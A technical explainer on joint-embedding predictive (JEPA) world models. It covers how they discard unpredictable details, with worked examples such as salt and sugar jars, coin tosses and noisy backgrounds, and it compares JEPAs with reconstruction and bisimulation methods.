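# Unpredictable details that matter to a goal, and what latent world models do with them

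## How a world model learns from video and takes a goal as an image

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change, usually given the actions of a robot or some other agent. It is mainly used for planning. Before a robot arm moves, software can try hundreds of possible movements inside the model and send the arm the one with the best predicted result. Some world models predict every pixel of the next video frame, while others predict only a short numerical summary of it. The best-known design of the second kind is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), proposed by LeCun (2022).

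A summary leaves things out, and LeCun intended this. He considered it an advantage that the model need not predict the ripples on a pond, which don't matter to someone who wants a cup moved across a table. But other details can be just as hard to predict, such as the outcome of a dice throw or the word on the side of a jar that still faces the wall, and people sometimes care about these a great deal. How well a model of this design can serve a person's goals depends on how often the unpredictable details are also unimportant.

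### Encoder, predictor and loss

A latent world model uses two neural networks, an encoder and a predictor. The encoder turns an image or video clip into a list of numbers, called the latent, which the model then uses in place of the original. The predictor predicts the next latent from the current one, usually together with an action. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example. Its encoder has about 5 million adjustable weights and reduces each frame to 192 numbers. Its predictor, about twice as large, predicts the next frame's 192 numbers from those of recent frames and the robot's actions.

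The context is the part of the input the model receives, and the target is the part whose latent it must predict. In LeWorldModel the context is the recent past and the target is the next frame, but the input doesn't have to be split by time. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) applied the design to still photographs. Its targets are four blocks, each covering 15 to 20 percent of the picture, and its context is one large block with the targets cut out.

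Training compares the predicted latent with the actual one. If z is the latent that the encoder computes for the target, and ẑ is the predictor's guess, the JEPA loss is the squared distance between them:

loss = ‖ẑ − z‖² = (ẑ₁ − z₁)² + (ẑ₂ − z₂)² + …

If each latent had only two numbers, a target of (3, 1) and a guess of (2, 1.5) would give a loss of (3 − 2)² + (1 − 1.5)² = 1.25. Training adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce the average loss over many clips. Some models add up absolute differences instead of squared ones, but what follows applies to them too.

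In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model in two stages. They first hid patches of more than a million hours of ordinary video and had the model predict the latents of the hidden patches. Then they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of robot video, with the robot's actions as input. Robot models still follow this recipe. *RoboJEPA* (2026), for example, keeps a V-JEPA encoder frozen and trains the predictor on a far larger mixture of robot demonstrations. But if the frozen encoder gives two scenes the same latent, the predictor cannot learn to tell them apart.

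### Collapse

A model that predicts pixels has a fixed frame to match. In a JEPA, the encoder produces the target as well as the context, so training can change the target. The loss can therefore fall because the predictor improves or because the latents become easier to predict.

The easier route ruins the model if taken to the extreme. Suppose the encoder outputs (0, 0) for every image. The predictor then outputs (0, 0) too, the loss is exactly zero, and the latent carries no information. This failure, in which all inputs get nearly the same latent, is called collapse.

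The usual protection against collapse is an anti-collapse term, an addition to the training loss that grows when latents fail to vary across inputs. LeCun suggested a version that keeps the spread of each latent number above a threshold and discourages the numbers from repeating one another. Maes and colleagues project a batch of latents onto 1,024 random directions and use a statistical test to measure how far the values along each direction depart from a standard bell curve. In a collapsed batch, the values along every direction bunch around a single point, so the penalty is high. They add this penalty to the loss with a default weight of 0.1. V-JEPA 2 has no such term. Its targets come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which also prevents collapse, though why this works is less well understood.

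An anti-collapse term forces latents to vary but does not specify what they should vary with. Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, encountered this problem with LeWorldModel's recipe. On a standard task, in which a disc pushes one large block, the model succeeded 98 percent of the time. On their own task, with several small objects that the disc rarely hits, it succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials. Both tasks used the anti-collapse term, and neither tripling its weight nor cutting it to a third helped. Random actions changed only 0.37 percent of the frame per step, against 0.64 percent on the standard task, so an encoder lost very little by ignoring the disc and the objects. The penalty can also be small even when the latents are far from the bell-shaped distribution it is meant to enforce, according to *LeJEPA Features Are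 Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026).

A model can therefore pass every check for collapse and still lack a particular detail. For example, a latent's 192 numbers may all vary across inputs and encode the position of every object on a table, but not which of two lamps is lit.

### Planning toward a photograph

To set such a model a task, a person supplies a goal image, a picture of the wanted outcome. The encoder turns it into a goal latent, z_g. A planner then draws many action sequences at random. For each one, it applies the predictor over and over to its own output until it has a predicted latent for the end of the sequence, ẑ_end, and it computes a cost:

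cost = ‖ẑ_end − z_g‖²

The planner keeps the best-scoring sequences, samples similar ones, and repeats this several times. The robot carries out the first action or the first few, the camera takes a new picture, and planning starts again.

Assran and colleagues did this on real robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in their training data. The planner evaluated 800 action sequences in each of ten rounds and took 16 seconds per action. With two intermediate goal pictures, the arms picked up a cup and put it where the picture showed it in 80 percent of trials, and did the same with a box in 65 percent. The model had no reward signal and no training on these tasks.

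The method's weak point is its reliance on latent distance. Hara and Suzuki (2026) stress in *Supervise What Decides Success* that nothing else ranks the candidate plans, while the person judges success by facts about the world. If the latent lacks one of those facts, the planner cannot take it into account.

A made-up example shows what can go wrong. Two jars stand on a kitchen counter, identical except that one is labeled "sugar" and the other "salt". A robot can carry one jar to a tray and put the other in a drawer. A person wants the sugar and gives the robot a photo of the sugar jar on the tray as its goal. A photo of the salt jar on the tray would differ only in the label.

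Suppose the encoder's two numbers are the jar's distance from the left end of the counter and its distance from the front edge, both in units of 10 centimetres. Both photos then have the latent (4, 2). Suppose a different encoder records the distance from the left end and the label, with 0 for sugar and 1 for salt. It gives the sugar photo (4, 0) and the salt photo (4, 1). The planner compares three plans:

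| Plan | Result | Cost if the latent lacks the label | Cost if the latent has the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sugar on the tray, 1 cm off the mark | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | Salt on the tray, exactly on the mark | 0 | 1 |
| C | Sugar left 10 cm short of the mark | 1 | 1 |

If the encoder drops the label, the planner chooses plan B, which gets a perfect score, over the plan that brings the right jar. A new photo taken at the end doesn't reveal the mistake, because the photo of salt on the tray also has the latent (4, 2). The person gets salt, but by every measure available to the planner, the plan succeeded. This example shows only what happens if an encoder loses printed words. Experiments are needed to find out how well actual encoders keep them.

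### Entropy and conditional entropy

"Hard to predict" has an exact measure. The entropy of an uncertain quantity X, in bits, is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over the possible values and p(x) is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, since a bet on heads is usually right. A fair die has log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

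Conditional entropy, H(X | C), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once the context C is known. Suppose X is the result of a fair die roll. If the context tells us only whether the result is odd or even, three faces remain possible and the conditional entropy is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. If the context is a clear photograph of the die at rest, the conditional entropy is zero. The result is unpredictable from a video frame before the throw but fully predictable from a frame after the die lands, so a claim that a detail is unpredictable is incomplete unless the context is specified.

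How well a JEPA can predict depends on the conditional entropy of the target's latent given the context's latent. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) points out that the loss can be small only when the context nearly determines the target latent, and that a bigger encoder cannot help where the raw context lacks the information. But training can change the target latent. Suppose one number in it records a coin toss that has not happened yet in the context, as 0 or 1. The best single guess is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time. If the encoder instead gives that number the same value for heads and tails, the error is zero.

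### Unpredictable, unhelpful, unimportant

A detail that the model cannot predict may still matter. A detail can be hard to predict from the context, unhelpful for predicting what follows, or unimportant to the person who set the goal, and it can have any one of these properties without the others.

The number rolled on a die in a board game is hard to predict. Once the die lands, the number determines how far a piece will move, so it helps predict the next few seconds of video, and it matters a lot to a player who needs a six. If the same die rolls off a table while a robot wipes the floor elsewhere, the number is equally hard to predict, but it doesn't help predict what happens next or affect the robot's task.

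Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, argues that the JEPA loss gives an encoder no reason to keep a feature whose next value is random, even when a reward depends on it. *Predictive Closure* (2026) replies that an encoder may keep such a feature if it helps to predict others. For example, a traffic light's next colour may be impossible to predict, but its present colour helps to predict whether a waiting cyclist will ride off, so an encoder that represents the cyclist may well keep the light. In that paper's experiments, an unpredictable feature became easier to read from the latent as it became more useful for predicting other features. The reply seems right, but it only narrows Pendharkar's worry to unpredictable features that don't help to predict others.

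Neither argument takes the person's goal into account, because the loss doesn't either. For example, the jar's label is one of the easiest things in the kitchen to predict from a frame that shows it, since printed words don't change. It helps predict almost nothing else, because salt and sugar jars move alike, but the cook needs it to tell salt from sugar. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, states the general result as a proposition that a latent can hold everything needed to predict future observations and still lack distinctions that affect the reward or the choice of action.

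### How to find out what a latent contains

Nobody can read a list of 192 numbers by eye, so most of the evidence about what encoders keep comes from linear probes, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. The experimenter freezes the encoder, so that training the probe doesn't change it, and collects latents for images in which the feature is known (lamp on, lamp off). The experimenter then trains a classifier that can only compare a weighted sum of the latent's numbers with a threshold, and tests it on new images. If the two cases are equally common, an accuracy near 0.50 is chance, and an accuracy near 1.00 means that the feature is in the latent and easy to extract. For a quantity such as position, the weighted sum estimates the value directly. Hara and Suzuki used such probes on a block-stacking task and found that the latents of four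 encoders gave the position of the robot's hand with typical errors of 2.1 to 4.0 centimetres, while success allowed an error of up to 2 centimetres.

A latent may hold a feature in a form that no weighted sum can extract, so a poor result from a linear probe does not prove that the feature is absent. In LeWorldModel, a linear probe's estimates of a pushed block's angle have a correlation of 0.90 with the true angle, while a small neural network's estimates have a correlation of 0.99.

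A good probe result can also mislead, because the planner uses latent distance, not the probe. In the jar example, suppose the second encoder records the label as 0 for sugar and 0.05 for salt. A probe could separate the two perfectly. But the wrong jar adds only 0.05², or 0.0025, to the squared latent distance. Placing the right jar a centimetre off adds more, so the planner brings salt again. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, measured this kind of mismatch in a reproduction of LeWorldModel on a simple navigation task. A linear probe accounted for over 99 percent of the variation in the agent's position, but the latent distance that the planner used correlated with true distance at only 0.43. Far from the goal, the latent distance fell as the agent moved further away. Hu, Dubost and Zhong (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*,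 describe the same problem in object manipulation, where an object's position and orientation can be easy to decode but barely affect the latent distance.

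## Why these models are designed to drop what they cannot predict

LeCun (2022) proposed the JEPA in the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. His case for leaving out details begins with the practical problem that no model can predict every pixel of every future video frame. The texture of a carpet, the leaves of a tree in the wind and the ripples on a pond cannot be predicted accurately over long periods, and even trying takes enormous resources.

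In *World Models*, a talk at ETH Zurich, LeCun (2026) used the lecture hall as an example. A camera turns across the room and stops halfway, and a model has to continue the video. The model can predict that the room ends somewhere and may have windows, but not the faces in the remaining rows or which chairs are empty, because the first half of the video doesn't contain that information.

Language models avoid this problem because their vocabulary is finite, so they can assign a probability to every possible next word. Nobody can list every possible next video frame. If a model predicts a single frame and is trained to minimise squared pixel error, the prediction with the lowest expected error is the average of all the possible frames. LeCun recalled that his early video predictors, which took four frames and predicted the next two, produced blurry images for this reason. Today's video generators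 don't blur, but he considers their task easier because they need to produce only one convincing continuation, not represent all the plausible ones.

A JEPA avoids the problem by comparing latents. If the encoder gives every arrangement of ripples the same latent, the predictor can get that latent exactly right without any information about the ripples.

### Four training criteria

An encoder that dropped everything would make prediction easier still. LeCun therefore sets four criteria that partly conflict:

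1. The context's latent should hold as much information as possible about the context.
2. The target's latent should hold as much information as possible about the target.
3. The target's latent should be easy to predict from the context's latent.
4. Any extra variable that helps the predictor should hold as little information as possible.

An encoder that recorded every pixel would keep all the information about the target, but the predictor would again have to predict the ripples. LeCun expects training to find a compromise that loses as little information as possible while keeping the latent predictable. The criteria measure only the amount of information, so a bit about the ripples counts as much as a bit about the result of a dice throw.

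### Invariance or an extra variable

These models can handle unpredictable content in two ways. The encoder can become invariant to it, which means that changing the detail leaves the latent unchanged, or the predictor can receive an additional input that represents whatever the context leaves open. LeCun calls this input the latent variable z, which is different from the z in the JEPA loss ‖ẑ − z‖², where z is the target's latent. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of that field, writes the JEPA predictor with a random input in the same place.

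LeCun's example is a video of a car approaching a fork in the road. The latents represent the car's position, orientation and speed. The encoder is invariant to the trees along the road and the texture of the sidewalk, so it leaves them out. The context doesn't reveal which branch the car will take, so the variable z represents the branch, with 0 for left and 1 for right, and the predictor makes one prediction for each value. During training the target is available, and only the prediction closer to it counts. During planning there is no target yet, so the planner has to sample values of z. It can then look for actions whose cost is low on average or varies little. Ten such forks in a row give 1,024 possible routes.

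The extra variable, z, has to be small, and one bit is enough for the fork. If z could hold as many numbers as the target's latent, the predictor could copy z to its output without using the context, with zero error for any target.

LeCun puts the car's choice of branch in z and has the encoder drop the leaves because only the branch matters to the car's journey. The four criteria don't make this distinction. An encoder that also dropped the branch would make prediction exact too, and it would use no z. Only the criterion about keeping information counts against that encoder, and by that measure the branch carries one bit, far less than the leaves.

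Some working models have no latent variable z. *VJEPA* (2026) adds an explicit distribution over outcomes and contrasts this with JEPA world models that predict deterministically. Without z, an encoder can reach zero error on an unpredictable detail only by leaving that detail out of its representation.

### Unpredictable and irrelevant in LeCun's own words

The criteria don't determine what a latent will keep, as LeCun acknowledges in section 4.5.2 of the position paper. He writes that the architectures of the encoder and predictor implicitly determine what counts as predictable, and that it would be useful to bias the model towards information relevant to a class of tasks. He suggests adding prediction heads, networks that take the predicted latent as input and learn to output variables known to matter for the task. For the robot with the two jars, a head might output "sugar" or "salt".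 If the latents lacked the label, the head would make errors, and training to reduce them would push the context encoder to include the label.

The same paper includes a "configurator", a module that prepares perception for the task at hand, because only a small part of what a system perceives is relevant to any one task. LeCun therefore does not simply equate the unpredictable with the irrelevant. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a preview of the paper, says that a driver can ignore the positions of individual leaves because they are irrelevant to driving, which is a better reason than their being hard to predict. The preview also describes how to build and train the configurator as a question that was still open.

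The passage doesn't mention that a head can output only what the context or z supplies, because its input is the predicted latent. A head can therefore help preserve a label that is already in view, which is easy to predict but also easy to lose from the latent, but it doesn't help with a coin toss that hasn't happened yet. Without z, the head's prediction of the toss can be no better than chance, and its error doesn't pass through the target's latent, where the result would have to appear. Whoever trains the model also has to know in advance which variables matter. The JEPA line of work has mostly aimed instead for what Maes and colleagues call generic, task-agnostic models that learn without rewards.

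In his shorter statements, LeCun comes closer to treating "irrelevant" and "unpredictable" as the same. In his slides for a lecture at Brown University in April 2026, also titled *World Models* (2026), he says that JEPAs can ignore "irrelevant and unpredictable details" and gives noise as the example. The phrase does not make clear whether a detail must be both. In Zurich he said that the encoder can eliminate all unpredictable information about the target, without limiting this to irrelevant information. AMI Labs, the company he now chairs, describes its models as "ignoring unpredictable details" and names healthcare and industrial process control among the intended uses. Even the position paper switches between the two words in section 4.6, where the encoders eliminate "irrelevant details" to make the latents more predictable, and two sentences later the details they eliminate are "unpredictable".

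The condition missing from the slide matters in practice, though a slide shouldn't be read as a precise statement. In the Zurich talk, LeCun also proposed guardrail objectives, which are extra terms in the objective that penalise plans likely to hurt someone. He argued that they make a system intrinsically safe because it can't act without optimising them. But the guardrails evaluate predicted latents, so if the encoder has dropped whether a stove is hot, a guardrail against hot stoves lacks the information it needs.

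### What it costs to keep a coin

The earlier example of a coin toss that the context can't reveal shows where the pressure to drop a detail comes from. Let one number in the latent record the toss as +1 for heads and −1 for tails. If the predictor guesses g, its average squared error is

½(1 − g)² + ½(−1 − g)² = 1 + g²

The best guess is g = 0, and the error is then 1.

If the same number instead records something the predictor can work out exactly, such as the height of a robot's gripper after a known movement, the error is zero. If the height is rescaled to vary as much as the coin did, a penalty on low variance doesn't change either. Replacing the coin with the gripper's height therefore lowers the total loss by 1.

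Partly predictable details add an intermediate amount of error. If the context contained a hint about the toss that was right nine times in ten, the best guess would be 0.8 in the direction of the hint, and the average error would be 0.36. In general, a latent number with a variance of 1 adds an error equal to the share of its variance that the context can't explain. An encoder limited to a few numbers gets the lowest error by using them for the features that the context explains most fully.

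It would be natural to conclude that the loss rewards predictable features. The prediction term doesn't:

| What the latent number records | Prediction error | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| The same value for every image | 0 | 0 |
| The gripper's height | 0 | 1 |
| The coin | 1 | 1 |

A model can predict a constant exactly as well as the gripper's height, which is why collapse is possible. Only the anti-collapse term rewards encoding the gripper's height over a constant, and any other predictable feature with the same variance would satisfy that term equally well. A model can lose the label on a jar this way. Encoding the label adds no prediction error, but the loss doesn't reward it over encoding the gripper, the counter or the angle of the light. *Predictive Closure* points out an exception for features that help to predict others, but a label rarely does.

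The calculation also assumes that features compete for space. Suppose instead that the latent has a spare number and no predictable feature to fill it. VICReg, the anti-collapse method in LeCun's paper, penalizes each number whose standard deviation falls below a threshold. If that threshold is 1, the penalty and the prediction error have equal weight, and the encoder records the coin as +s or −s, then the loss is s² + (1 − s). The loss is 1 if the encoder drops the coin (s = 0) or records it at full strength (s = 1), and lowest, at 0.75, when s = ½. Training therefore favors recording the coin at half strength. A linear probe could still read it without error, but the squared distance between heads and tails, which a planner uses, would be 1 instead of 4.

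An encoder with a spare number in its output may still drop the unpredictable detail. VICReg checks for repetition only by measuring correlation, which can miss some repetition. If the gripper's height h ranges evenly from −1 to 1, then h² is uncorrelated with h and just as easy to predict. The encoder can therefore fill the spare number with a rescaled h² without penalty, even though h² adds no information beyond h.

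### Encoders that the loss cannot reach through the target

This applies most directly to models in which training can adjust the target's latent, such as LeWorldModel, which Maes and colleagues train end to end. If the coin's latent is +1 or −1 and the model guesses 0, a training step moves the latent toward 0. The latents for heads and tails therefore move closer together unless the anti-collapse term keeps them apart.

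V-JEPA 2 takes its targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and training treats those targets as fixed (a "stopped gradient"). The predictor still settles on a guess of 0, with an average error of 1, but no correction passes through the target to the network that recorded the coin, so training doesn't directly push that network to discard the coin.

Training doesn't force the model to keep the coin toss either. The encoder that reads the context changes only in ways that help predict the target, and the last toss doesn't help predict the next one. The copy follows this encoder, so its record of the coin may fade or persist. The calculation doesn't settle which, so the claim that such models drop unpredictable details has to rest on experiments.

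### A die that has already landed

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby made a related claim in *Predictability, Complexity, and Learning* (2001), long before anyone proposed a JEPA. They argued that only information about the future is useful. The idea is appealing, since actions can change only what comes later. Its measure is predictive information, the number of bits by which knowing the past reduces uncertainty about the future:

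I(past; future) = H(future) − H(future | past)

By the standard of Bialek and colleagues, a player should remember an unpredictable detail if it helps predict what happens next. For example, nothing predicts the roll of a die in a board game, but once the die has landed, a photograph of it supplies all 2.58 bits of information about the piece's next move.

Both tests apply to a JEPA that learns from video, because each frame serves first as a target and then as context. The result of a die throw adds to the prediction error in the frame where it first appears, but not in later frames while the die lies still. Suppose somebody tosses the coin once every 20 frames, it stays in view the rest of the time, and the context shows when a toss is coming. The predictor has an error of 1 on one frame in 20 and none on the rest, an average of 0.05. A coin tossed afresh in every frame has an average error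 of 1. An encoder therefore reduces the error much less by dropping results that stay in view, and training may favor keeping them if they help to predict other things.

Training on video rewards a model for keeping a detail only to the extent that it helps predict later video. The label on the salt jar reveals a lot about how a cake will taste, but no camera records taste. A person may also care about what happens outside the frame or after the recording ends.

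### What the argument assumes

Put together, the case for leaving out unpredictable details has four premises:

1. Predicting every detail of a video is impossible, or too wasteful to be worth attempting.
2. Training a JEPA removes the details that the context can't predict.
3. Training keeps the predictable details that a planner needs.
4. The details that training removes don't affect whether people get what they want.

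The lecture hall example makes it hard to dispute that full prediction is impossible. The coin calculation supports the claim that training removes unpredictable details, at least when there isn't room for every feature and training can adjust the target. It does not support the claim that useful predictable details survive, and Strohm and colleagues' disc, which the model's own actions moved, is a counterexample to that claim.

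Dice, printed labels and the identity of a particular object all test the last premise, that unpredictable details don't matter to the goal. Neither the criteria nor the calculation supports it. LeCun's examples make it plausible because almost nobody has plans that depend on the ripples in a pond. The same mathematics would have looked like a reason for caution if he had begun with a roulette wheel, where a bet depends on a number that nobody can predict.

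### The case for a loss tied to observations

In *Critiques of World Models*, Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025) object to leading approaches to world modelling and propose a different architecture. They define a world model as a generative model that takes a state and an action and samples a possible next state from a probability distribution. Its main purpose, in their view, is to simulate "all actionable possibilities of the real world". They give the example of someone who sees a person crying and wonders whether to help. The crying might stop, or it might continue but with gratitude, or the helper might end up exhausted. The decision depends on all of these outcomes, though none is certain. They also want a generative loss grounded in observation data, so that the model is trained against what the sensors recorded and not only against its own latents.

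In the example of the two jars, such a loss could penalize a latent that has lost which jar holds the salt. Without that information, the model can at best redraw the next frame with a smear of both words on each jar, which raises the loss. A latent that kept the labels would avoid this error. The blur that LeCun counts against pixel prediction is useful here because it shows that something predictable is missing. A JEPA loss gives no such signal, because the prediction can be perfect once the encoder has dropped the labels from both context and target.

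The best argument for latent prediction is that an observation loss, at least one computed on pixels, weights details by the area they cover. If a label covers a thousandth of the picture and a tree outside the window fills a third, the error from the leaves will far outweigh the error from the label, and a model of limited size may use its capacity on the leaves and still fail to represent the label. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, give latent prediction some theoretical support. They derive a bound that connects a JEPA's training error to how far its plans fall short of the best ones. In their analysis, the size of the latent trades off how closely the model can approximate the world against how much error comes from limited data. In their experiments, latent prediction held up better when observations were unpredictable.

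That reply addresses the proposal to predict pixels but not the worry about the labels. A model that is robust to leaves can still bring the wrong jar. The objection is strongest for details that are visible now and won't change, since a loss tied to observations gives at least a small reward for keeping them. For a toss that hasn't happened yet, the choice of loss matters less. A model that gives a single guess will fail whether it predicts pixels or latents. It needs a way to represent several outcomes, which Xing and colleagues get from sampling and LeCun gets from z. With either method, the latent must still distinguish heads from tails.

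## Moving backgrounds and sensor noise, where dropping detail helps

If a television is playing behind a robot arm, most of what changes in the camera's picture has nothing to do with the arm. Details of the programme wouldn't help a model predict the arm's movement, and the model couldn't predict them anyway. LeCun's argument works best for unpredictable, unimportant detail like this, where a good deal of evidence supports it under certain conditions.

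### Why reconstruction spends capacity on the background

A model that learns by reconstruction compresses an image into a latent and then redraws the image from it. Training reduces squared pixel error, so it favors a latent that records whatever makes the pixels vary most. Suppose the latent has room for one number, the brightness of the background accounts for 100 units of pixel variance, and the position of the arm accounts for 1. The model records the brightness because doing so removes 100 units of error instead of 1, even if the brightness is random in every frame.

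Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, measured how poorly learning by reconstruction suits recognition. On TinyImagenet, a collection of small photographs, a classifier reached 45 percent accuracy when trained on only the components that vary most across the collection, which held 90 percent of the pixel variance. A classifier trained on the components that vary least, which held only 20 percent of the variance, reached 55 percent. Backgrounds made the mismatch worse. For images without a background, a latent one fifth the size of the image was enough to do both reconstruction and classification well. A large enough latent can hold both high-variance and low-variance components, but the model learns the low-variance ones last.

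Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, reduced the problem to 102 numbers per observation. Two gave a position that changed with the agent's actions, and the other 100 were redrawn at random at every step. All varied about equally, so training an encoder for reconstruction did not favor the position, and the encoder recovered it only when the latent was nearly as large as the observation. They also trained an encoder to make each latent identifiable from the previous latent and the action. That encoder kept almost nothing but the position, and a probe read the position from its latents with an error about a hundred times smaller than from those of the reconstruction encoder.

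A changing background can also displace information about actions. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, studied models that learn from video without action labels. Such a model compresses the change between two frames into a short code, then rebuilds the second frame from the first frame and the code. The code should describe the action. But a new background is visible only in the second frame, so the model can redraw it only if the code describes it too. In their simulations, the code described the action less well as the background switched more often.

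### When latent prediction does better

Latent prediction doesn't always beat reconstruction. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, worked out when it does for linear models, which they could solve exactly. Both kinds of model learn from randomly altered copies of each image. A reconstruction model restores the original from an altered copy, while a joint-embedding model gives two altered copies similar latents. The images contain signal and irrelevant noise, and the alterations can add more noise of the same kind, with strength α. At α = 1, the added noise varies as much as the noise already in the images.

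They asked how large α must be before a model trained on unlimited noisy data ignores the noise completely. If the alterations consist only of this noise, their conditions reduce to

reconstruction: α² > λ/s − 1

joint embedding: α² > 0

where λ is the variance of the strongest noise component and s is the variance of the weakest signal component. If the noise varies ten times as much as the signal, reconstruction needs α² above 9, but any amount is enough for joint embedding. If the noise varies less than the signal, reconstruction needs no added noise at all, while joint embedding still needs some. Reconstruction is therefore the safer choice for weak noise, and joint embedding for strong noise. More data cannot make up for unsuitable alterations in either family, although it can in supervised learning.

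Experiments on photographs matched the prediction for strong noise. Van Assel and colleagues corrupted the images with pixelation, blur or random noise at several levels of severity and trained linear probes to classify them. From the mildest level to the harshest, accuracy fell by an average of 25.1 percent for MAE, which reconstructs hidden patches of an image, compared with 10.5 percent for DINO and 12.4 percent for BYOL, which are joint-embedding methods. None of the three methods predicts what happens next in a video.

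In video, changes between frames can replace the alterations. If the background flickers, successive frames contain different noise, and an encoder can make their latents agree by ignoring it. A still background puts the same noise in both frames, which corresponds to α = 0. In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, Sobal and colleagues (2022) tested JEPAs on both kinds of background, using videos of a dot moving in a square over random noise or small photographs. The background either changed in every frame or stayed fixed for all 17 frames but differed between videos. After training the models on a million videos, they used linear probes to read the dot's position.

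The JEPAs performed well with flickering backgrounds and, unlike the reconstruction model, needed no retuning as the noise got brighter. They failed with fixed backgrounds, where an encoder can copy the noise into its latent and leave out the dot. The next latent is then perfectly predictable, and latents still vary between videos, which satisfies the anti-collapse term. The total loss is therefore zero even though the latent contains nothing about the dot. A tuned reconstruction model located the dot over both kinds of background, as long as the noise was no more than 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

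The advantage of dropping detail therefore applies to static, sensor noise and flickering leaves, but not to wallpaper. Sobal and colleagues suggested that a driving model trained on dashcam video might represent the slow, predictable clouds and neglect the other cars. Flickering noise is also easy to drop because it evolves independently of the dot, so keeping it would not help predict anything else. *Predictive Closure* identified this exception.

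### Bisimulation

Getting rid of wallpaper takes a criterion other than predictability. Bisimulation supplies one: two states count as the same if they bring the same rewards and lead, under the same actions, to the same later states. The later states have to pass the same test, so a difference counts if it affects a reward at any point in the future. A graded version measures how far apart two states x and y are:

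d(x, y) = |r(x) − r(y)| + γ W(next states of x, next states of y)

Here r is the reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1. W is the average distance under d between the possible next states of x and those of y, paired to make that average as small as possible. If a simulated walker is in the same pose in two states, with a football match behind it in one and a cooking show in the other, both states give the same reward and lead to the same next poses, so the distance between them is zero however different the pixels are.

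Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trained an encoder so that distances between its latents matched this measure. They tested it on simulated bodies, including a walker and a running cheetah. With a plain background, SLAC, which learns by reconstruction, generally did best. When they added drifting coloured circles to the background, the other methods began to fall behind the bisimulation method, and with real video clips it did substantially better than all of them.

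One of the methods that performed worse learned by predicting future latents, without using the reward to decide what to keep. Zhang and colleagues argued that such a method is trained to capture everything predictable in the picture, whether or not it is relevant. Their result therefore supports discarding the background, but it doesn't show that latent prediction alone will discard it.

In a highway driving simulator, the bisimulation method succeeded in 24 percent of drives. DeepMDP, which learns by predicting rewards and latents, succeeded in 17 percent, and an agent that learned directly from pixels succeeded in 12 percent. The bisimulation method also drove further on average, though it crashed harder than DeepMDP. *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation* (2022) later reported that adding bisimulation improved performance in some environments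 and made no difference in others. Researchers still use tests of this kind. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026), for example, evaluates agents against background videos they did not see in training.

The reward determines which details the encoder keeps, so the latent suits only tasks that depend on the same details. Zhang and colleagues found that an encoder trained for walking also worked for standing and running. They noted that it would not work for picking up objects, because a reward for walking does not train the encoder to represent them.

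### The same idea in a JEPA world model

In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) applied bisimulation to a model that plans toward goal images. They started from DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the latents of a frozen, pretrained image encoder. They trained a second encoder on top of the frozen one to reduce the 384 numbers for each image patch to 32, using a bisimulation loss to remove the background.

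The background changed only after training. In a maze task, DINO-WM reached the goal in 40 of 50 trials with the original background and in 24 with a strong colour gradient. The bisimulation model reached it in 39 trials with either background. Averaged over five changes, DINO-WM's success rate fell by 21.5 percent, while the bisimulation model's rose by 3.1 percent. With moving dots in the maze, DINO-WM succeeded in only one fewer trial out of 50, so most of its decline came from unfamiliar still backgrounds.

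On a block-pushing task with little training data, changing the background lowered DINO-WM's success rate by an average of 47.6 percent relative to the original background, and the bisimulation model's by 7.8 percent. Moving dots did the most harm to both. The tradeoff was that the bisimulation model had a lower success rate on the original background, 36 percent against DINO-WM's 48. It still did better across the changed backgrounds, at about 33 percent against 25.

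JEPAs train without rewards, so Toso and colleagues left the reward term out of the distance. They report that their tasks did not need it, but other tasks might. In the example of the salt and sugar jars, if sugar on the tray earns a reward of 1 and salt earns 0, the reward term puts the two outcomes at least 1 apart, so the encoder has to keep the label. Without that term, the distance between two states is γ times the distance between their next states. The jars move alike and their labels never change, so the distance d between them must satisfy d = γd, which is true only if d = 0. A loss based on this distance pushes the encoder to merge salt with sugar.

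The distance without rewards allows all states to merge, so Toso and colleagues add an anti-collapse term to prevent this. Which details the latents keep depends heavily on the design of that term. The pretrained latents varied most along a direction that mostly reflected the background, so the researchers designed the term to preserve variation in other directions. This was sensible for a maze with a distracting floor, but it relied on their knowing that the floor was the distraction.

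### The noisy television

In research on exploration, agents actively sought the unpredictable backgrounds that the encoders discussed so far were meant to ignore. An agent in a large maze may wander for a long time before it finds any reward, so researchers sometimes add a curiosity reward equal to the error of the agent's own world model. The agent then goes where its predictions fail, learns to predict what happens there, and moves on. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tried this in a nine-room maze with a reward only in the last room. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, while curious agents usually learned to reach it every time.

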